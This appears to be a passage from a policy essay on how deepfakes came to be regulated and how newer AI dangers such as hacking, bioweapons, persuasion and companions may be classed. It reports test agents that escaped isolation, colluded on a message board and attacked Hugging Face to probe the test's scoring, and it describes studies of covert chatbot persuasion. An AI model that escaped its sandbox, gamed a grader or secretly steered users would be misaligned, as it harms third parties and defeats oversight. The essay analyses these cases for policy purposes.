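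Klein and Kleinman could answer that schoolgirls had cultural resources, because almost everyone already agreed that a child should not appear naked on the internet. The actresses of 2017 were richer but had less of this support, since many people assumed that a famous woman had to put up with such things. This answer is fair, but it stretches the idea of power a long way, because almost any winner can be shown to have had resources if sympathy counts as one.

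The resources of a ban's opponents also matter. Until 2026, nudification's defenders were anonymous operators who did not turn up in court. Then xAI, which had money, lawyers and the support of the Justice Department, challenged Minnesota's ban, and an appeals court suspended it two months after it took effect. The court gave no reasons, so xAI's wealth may have had nothing to do with the suspension, but an operator in hiding could not have brought the case.

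The Take It Down Act passed easily, but it leaves an ordinary woman to find the images, send each platform a request and report any platform that ignores it, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. It does not let her sue the platform herself. The NO FAKES Act would let a label sue for fixed sums and recover its legal fees if somebody copied one of its singers.

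### The people nobody asked

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked SCOT in his early 1990s essay *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. Brey sums up the essay in four complaints. SCOT leaves out what technologies do to people after the design is settled. It covers the groups that shaped a technology but not those that were affected and shut out. It omits deeper cultural and social causes, and any momentum technology has of its own. It also provides no judgment of whether an outcome was good or bad.

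The complaint about excluded groups applies fairly strongly to face-swapping. SCOT researchers find the relevant groups by asking a few participants who else matters, then asking the people they name the same question, and so on. A researcher who began on r/deepfakes would have heard about programmers, moderators, platforms and reporters. The women whose faces were used would have come up as material, and the performers whose bodies were used might not have come up at all. Alia Janine spoke for the performers in Cole's first article, but nine years later they still have no settled place in the argument. They don't appear in the table above because no public dispute over their treatment got far enough to have an outcome.

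In defence of SCOT, Pinch and Bijker had already answered an earlier critic, Stewart Russell, by saying that the relevant groups include people who suffer from a technology as well as those who use it, according to an annotation in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology*. One such group in their work was the villagers who threw stones at cyclists. Pinch later conceded that early SCOT work had avoided questions of power, but called this "not an inherent limitation in the approach" (quoted in Klein and Kleinman). Brey largely agrees. He thinks most of Winner's complaints, though not the one about deeper causes, concern the narrow scope of the studies and not a fault in the method.

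Bijker (1990), in *Do not despair*, says that power needs to be explained and should not serve as the explanation. In the fluorescent lighting case, General Electric got its lamp past the electricity companies but had to change the design to suit them. Saying that the stronger side won doesn't explain this result, because we can only tell which side was stronger by looking at the result.

That objection works well against loose claims about power. Anyone who said the labels won in Tennessee because they were powerful would have to explain why they failed in the Senate with the same power. The objection works less well against Klein and Kleinman, who wrote 12 years later and named resources that a researcher can check before knowing who won, such as a union's membership or a company's legal budget.

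Bijker also describes three situations in which technologies develop. When no group dominates, new designs multiply and success depends on winning supporters. When one group dominates, it defines both the problem and the acceptable solutions. When two entrenched groups disagree, arguments that persuade one side rarely persuade the other, so both appeal to outsiders and look for a design that protects the interests of each. The dispute over training data looks very much like the third situation. While AI companies and picture agencies fought in court, Getty and Adobe built generators from licensed pictures. This suited owners of large picture libraries, but the entrenched groups did not include illustrators with a few hundred drawings.

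Bijker (2010), in *How is technology made?*, says that SCOT is relativist only in method, so a researcher who follows it can still take sides politically. The field has also become more practical. Bijker (2017), in *Constructing Worlds*, describes a two-year public discussion of nanotechnology that he helped to run in the Netherlands, with thousands of participants. Nobody organised a similar discussion about face-swapping before its code was public.

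Winner's complaint about deeper causes is the hardest to dismiss. Every person whom Ajder and colleagues could identify in deepfake pornography was a woman, and 96% of the image models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues examined depicted women. The software doesn't require this, and the bargaining between hobbyists, platforms, journalists and legislators doesn't explain it, because the men who made the videos already preferred to depict women. SCOT can be used to describe how that preference met resistance, but explaining the preference itself requires looking at relations between men and women that are far older than the software.

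### How much eight cases can prove

The table has eight cases, but six factors that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so many different explanations would fit the table equally well. The cases are also not independent, because one phone call triggered two of them, later laws used wording similar to Reddit's, and several companies appear repeatedly.

The factors also overlap. Organised buyers usually want tools with many lawful uses, so rule-makers tend to be able to separate the uses that have buyers from the abuses. A triggering event is nearly always a story about a victim. There are too few cases to tell how much each factor contributed.

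The comparison is also limited because people argued publicly about all eight uses. Phones use neural networks to sharpen faces and remove noise from calls, and hardly anyone has demanded a law about it. Without cases like these, the comparison can suggest why the arguments ended as they did but not why they began.

The evidence comes mostly from the United States and Europe, and rules elsewhere are sometimes very different. South Korea punishes people for watching sexual deepfakes, which goes further than any American or European law described here. It also bans deepfakes in campaigning for 90 days before an election. American judges would probably strike down such a ban, so the "disputed" entry for election deepfakes may have more to do with the First Amendment than with the videos themselves.

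## How are newer dangerous capabilities likely to be classed?

Eight cases are too few to prove a theory, but they allow testable guesses about newer AI capabilities. People are already arguing about cyber-attack, biological design, persuasion and companionship. With face-swapping, the abuse came before the definitions. Men had posted fake pornography for weeks before the word "deepfake" became widely known, and legislators took more than a year to define it. For most of the newer capabilities, AI companies and regulators wrote definitions before there was much harm to point to.

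### Definitions before victims

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which capabilities would make a model count as dangerous, and what the company will do if one of its models has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and regulators in California, New York and the EU built on them.

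The frameworks use thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyber-attack. A model in the top tier could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses.

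Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that companies that sign must always assess four "specified" systemic risks and must also look for others. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses similar risks.

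| Risk | EU code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Specified | Three tiers | Threshold levels | Two thresholds, chemical and biological only |
| Cyber-attack | Specified | Three tiers | Threshold levels | No threshold of its own |
| Manipulation | Specified | Named, but no tiers | Threshold level | No threshold |
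| Loss of control over a model | Specified | Three tiers, mostly provisional | Covered together with automated AI research | Threshold for misaligned AI |
| Harm from AI companions | Not specified | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Independent evaluators also have a say in how these capabilities are classed. METR, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models and study how they misbehave, but they usually need AI companies' permission to see the most important evidence.

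Hobbyists gave face-swapping its first meaning, but the companies that make newer AI models are defining the dangers of those models themselves, with little input from the people who might be harmed. The companies disagree with each other and sometimes change their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main safety framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this made a mandatory test voluntary. Five months later Google added a category for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In a newer framework, written partly to satisfy the EU code, OpenAI names manipulation again but describes its approach as "exploratory". The companies now use the same name for this danger but do not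 agree on how to recognise it, much as happened with "deepfake".

Thresholds have also proved hard to fix in advance. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and in the current version it admits that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise about the second. GovAI reasonably prefers honesty about such limits to commitments a company would not keep, but a threshold that a company can redefine when a model approaches it is weak evidence that the classification is settled.

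These documents cover only very large harms, which leaves out a lot. Any number of school cases like the one in Almendralejo would still not amount to a single incident with 50 deaths. If a safety framework like today's had existed in 2017, it would have missed nearly everything that people later came to regard as the harm of face-swapping. The companies handle smaller harms through usage policies, which get far less scrutiny.

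### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is difficult to judge when to control a technology. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know the effects, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

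In November 2017 face-swapping was largely one man's program, and Reddit could probably have slowed its spread by closing a forum or two. But at that point nobody had counted the videos or heard from a schoolgirl who had been targeted. The code had been public for years by the time one spoke to Congress.

Safety frameworks try to escape the dilemma by predicting the effects. Collingridge doubted that anyone could do this well, and advised people to prefer decisions that they could easily correct later. A filter that a company runs on its own servers fits this advice because the company can loosen or tighten it in a day, while an open-weight release does not because nobody can recall the model.

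### Cyber-attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They seem to have attacked the site mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

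OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning, though they had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The account is much weaker evidence of who was to blame, because it did not cover OpenAI's own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says that the text notes any important omissions.

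There are at least three descriptions of the break-in. OpenAI calls it "misaligned model activity" and says that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. Attorneys general from several states treat it as a public safety failure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to a model that OpenAI "released", which makes the case sound like one about a defective consumer product. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype it never meant to release. METR treats the break-in as a type of accident that needs independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

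Existing law fits awkwardly because breaking into a computer, though a crime for decades, is normally an offence only if a person meant to do it, and here apparently nobody did. When California sued on 16 November, it relied on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests on more than 80 occasions, but told the public about only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while testing them. A court could impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The total would be small for OpenAI unless the judge counted a very large number of violations, so the orders California wants about future testing are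 more important.

Unlike nudification, AI hacking has respectable buyers, such as banks and hospitals that want to find the holes in their own systems before criminals do. In August OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest cyber threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, but argued in the same post that defenders should have such models. Some of the urgency came from the prospect that others would soon develop similar models, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

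A company that offers a model to the public can limit misuse through its servers, where it can check customers and refuse requests. Those checks would not have protected Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. The break-in could have been stopped in OpenAI's own test environment. Rules on AI hacking will therefore probably cover how developers contain and monitor their models, as well as what they sell. Legislators could follow the EU's nudification ban, which already requires reasonable safeguards from suppliers.

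### Biological design

Almost everyone accepts that helping somebody make a biological weapon is wrong, and nobody had to be injured by an AI-designed one first. In the earlier cases, a use needed identifiable victims before people treated it as a harm. Biological weapons were already classed as harmful. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since the 1970s, and after a pandemic people can easily imagine the victims. Anthropic's second biological threshold refers to weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

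Drug companies and biologists describe the same capability as a way to design proteins, vaccines and treatments. They are organised, well funded and easy to defend in public. If the earlier pattern holds, biological design in general should be accepted as legitimate, while its use for weapons remains condemned. Companies already make this distinction. Anthropic, for example, uses automated filters to block dangerous requests but exempts trusted users from some of those filters.

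It is less clear how much a model helps. A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline makes sense because otherwise each new model would look harmless beside the last. But it also means that a model can cross the line while adding little to what people can already get from its competitors. OpenAI also says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it. So when a company announces that a model is "high risk", it may only have been unable to rule the risk out.

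Someone who wants to turn a design into an organism usually has to buy synthetic DNA, so the companies that make it can also stop misuse, outside the AI industry. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that the usual screening software missed many dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned, and that an update caught most but not all of them.

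Specialised biological models are another gap, because researchers often publish them for anyone to download. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Excluding data is one of the few precautions that a developer of an open-weight model can take, although a determined expert might train the model further on some of what was left out.

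### Persuasion

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether AI persuasion is dangerous. One of them, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with ordinary people, tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, across almost 19,000 text conversations. AI moved people's opinions on policy 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In a separate fundraising test, where people could donate part of a £1 bonus, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

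The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to a person's length and speed, it only matched the debaters, who had by then been coached with the AI that had beaten them. People's views tended to move further when they were given more factual claims, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the opinions of people who had not agreed to a debate. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had built. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue covertly against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of this moved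 opinion by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points.

The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never heard it mentioned. Those who did hear it did not change their views much. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

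The studies are compatible, because AI is very persuasive when someone sits through a long argument with it, but people rarely do. Even then, most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Velez and colleagues admit that a determined company could do more than they did, for example by retraining the model instead of only changing its instructions, and that even small effects could decide a close election.

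Campaigns, charities and advertisers would buy AI persuasion openly, and many would have no reason to be ashamed of it. Some researchers see it as a remedy for false beliefs, since chatbots have persuaded people to question conspiracy theories. The EU code and Google instead frame it as manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about power, because wealthy groups may get the best models and the companies that own the models could decide which causes the models will argue for. But they note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete.

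The people harmed by secret persuasion would be scattered and may never know that it happened. In the earlier pattern, technologies with organised buyers and scattered victims came to be accepted. American law also favours acceptance of open persuasion, which has strong free-speech protection. For hidden persuasion, the EU's AI Act already bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and American consumer law might apply to a company that lied about what its chatbot was doing.

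Secret steering, unlike secret hacking, has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. Users might miss a subtler attempt, but a routine audit would be more likely to catch it.

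### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Some parents and Florida's attorney general describe such chatbots as dangerous products. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general said the company had "put children at great risk" (AP, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). His office accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children while suppressing internal warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Smalley reports that others have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT contributed to some users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

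As with Grok and nudification, the best-known product in the dispute is a general-purpose one, ChatGPT. It can be a companion, but most people use it for other things, and a rule limited to apps that advertise friendship would not cover it.

Unlike the customers of nudification services, users of AI companions are willing to defend them. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, and many people complained that they had lost a friend. The company restored it to paying customers within days. AI companions have identifiable victims, but they also have committed users and the backing of large companies. The same combination led to long disputes over artists' work and election deepfakes.

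Age-based rules could resolve the dispute over companion chatbots, since most of the public concern is about children, while the users who defend companions are largely adults. Legislators have regulated alcohol and gambling by age and have begun to do the same with companion chatbots. A California law of 2025 requires operators to remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to have a plan for users who mention suicide.

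Product liability law, which holds makers responsible for defective goods, may also apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's death proceed against Character.AI, a companion service, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Rules can be enforced through the companies that host the chatbots and the app stores that distribute them, but age checks are the weak point because a 13-year-old can type in an earlier birth year.

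### Forecasts

| Capability | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Companies sell their strongest hacking models only to vetted customers, and the law makes developers contain models during tests | The strongest models stay on company servers | A major government bans such models even for vetted defenders, or leading companies sell them to anyone without legal trouble |
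| Biological design | Public chatbots refuse weapon-related requests, while approved laboratories get fuller access | Investigators trace no attack to an AI model | A leading company drops its filters and regulators accept it, or a government bans design models for ordinary drug research |
| Persuasion | Labelled AI canvassing is ordinary, and people treat secret steering by a chatbot's owner as a harm | Somebody exposes a clear commercial or political case | Several large democracies ban labelled canvassing, or an exposed company pays no penalty and loses few users |
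| AI companions | Adults use them freely, and companies owe children special duties | Courts let Florida's main claims go ahead | Major chatbots offer companionship to children with no age checks or extra duties, or a US state bans it for adults |

The companion forecast is probably the most likely to hold, because some of it is already law and treating users differently by age has worked elsewhere. The persuasion forecast is the weakest, because it depends on a scandal and nobody can predict when one will come.

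### Where the comparison breaks down

Legislators classified the earlier technologies gradually, learning from each new kind of victim as injuries accumulated. Learning this way about designed pathogens would be intolerable, because the first event could kill a great many people. The break-in at Hugging Face did little lasting damage, but one of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. If that is right, the break-in was the triggering event for any legislators who are waiting for one.

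Hacking tools also differ from nudification tools because defenders need them too. Legislators could ban nudification tools without leaving anybody less protected, because a woman does not need one to defend herself against one. A hospital that wants to find the flaws in its network needs nearly the same model as a criminal who wants to exploit them. Banning the model would hurt both, and banning only its misuse would reach the criminal too late. The remaining option is to restrict who may have it. Explosives and prescription drugs are already regulated this way, but such rules played little part in the earlier disputes, where even the strictest laws applied to all of a company's customers alike. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small charity that runs its own website may find it harder to qualify than a bank.

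Because a few companies hold the strongest models, a government can bring their leaders together and press them to stop, which would have been impossible with everyone who had a copy of Stable Diffusion. But restraint works only if every company keeps to it. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks after Stable Diffusion appeared. The companies' frameworks account for this problem. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic says that a pause by one developer could let less careful developers set the pace. Concentration also gives the companies unusual influence over what counts as dangerous, because they know the most about their models. They also have the most to gain from a definition that restricts only their competitors.

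### Naming the wrong harm

A serious argument against classing a technology early is that people will probably focus on the wrong danger. Collingridge's own example was a British royal commission of the 1900s that considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem motor cars would cause. More recently, the fear that political deepfakes would decide elections led to many state laws, while the women in sexual deepfakes waited years for protection.

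Something similar may be happening with persuasion. The alarm rests largely on experiments in which researchers paid people to argue with a chatbot, but Velez and colleagues found that the same technique has little effect when people use a chatbot as they please. The lists in the safety frameworks could also draw attention away from companion chatbots. None of the lists includes them, although most of the lawsuits about real injuries concern ordinary conversations.

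The July break-in makes the record of naming dangers early more mixed. OpenAI's cyber tiers mostly describe a model that helps a malicious person or attacks on somebody's orders, but the company's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The same framework, like the EU code, also lists loss of control, which includes conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft, if a person did it. Both documents therefore covered this general kind of event in advance, though OpenAI's tiers for it were still provisional and did not prevent the break-in.

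The harm from misjudging which capability is dangerous depends on the rule that follows. A ban aimed at the wrong danger restricts people without protecting anyone, and it may be hard to repeal. Some states have already spent years in court over their election laws. A duty to test models, keep records and report accidents is much less of a burden, and it produces knowledge that is missing when a technology is regulated early. If OpenAI had been required to report each loss of control when it happened, the public would not have had to learn the number of incidents from a lawsuit. Such a duty would be worth having even if hacking turns out to be the wrong thing to worry about.
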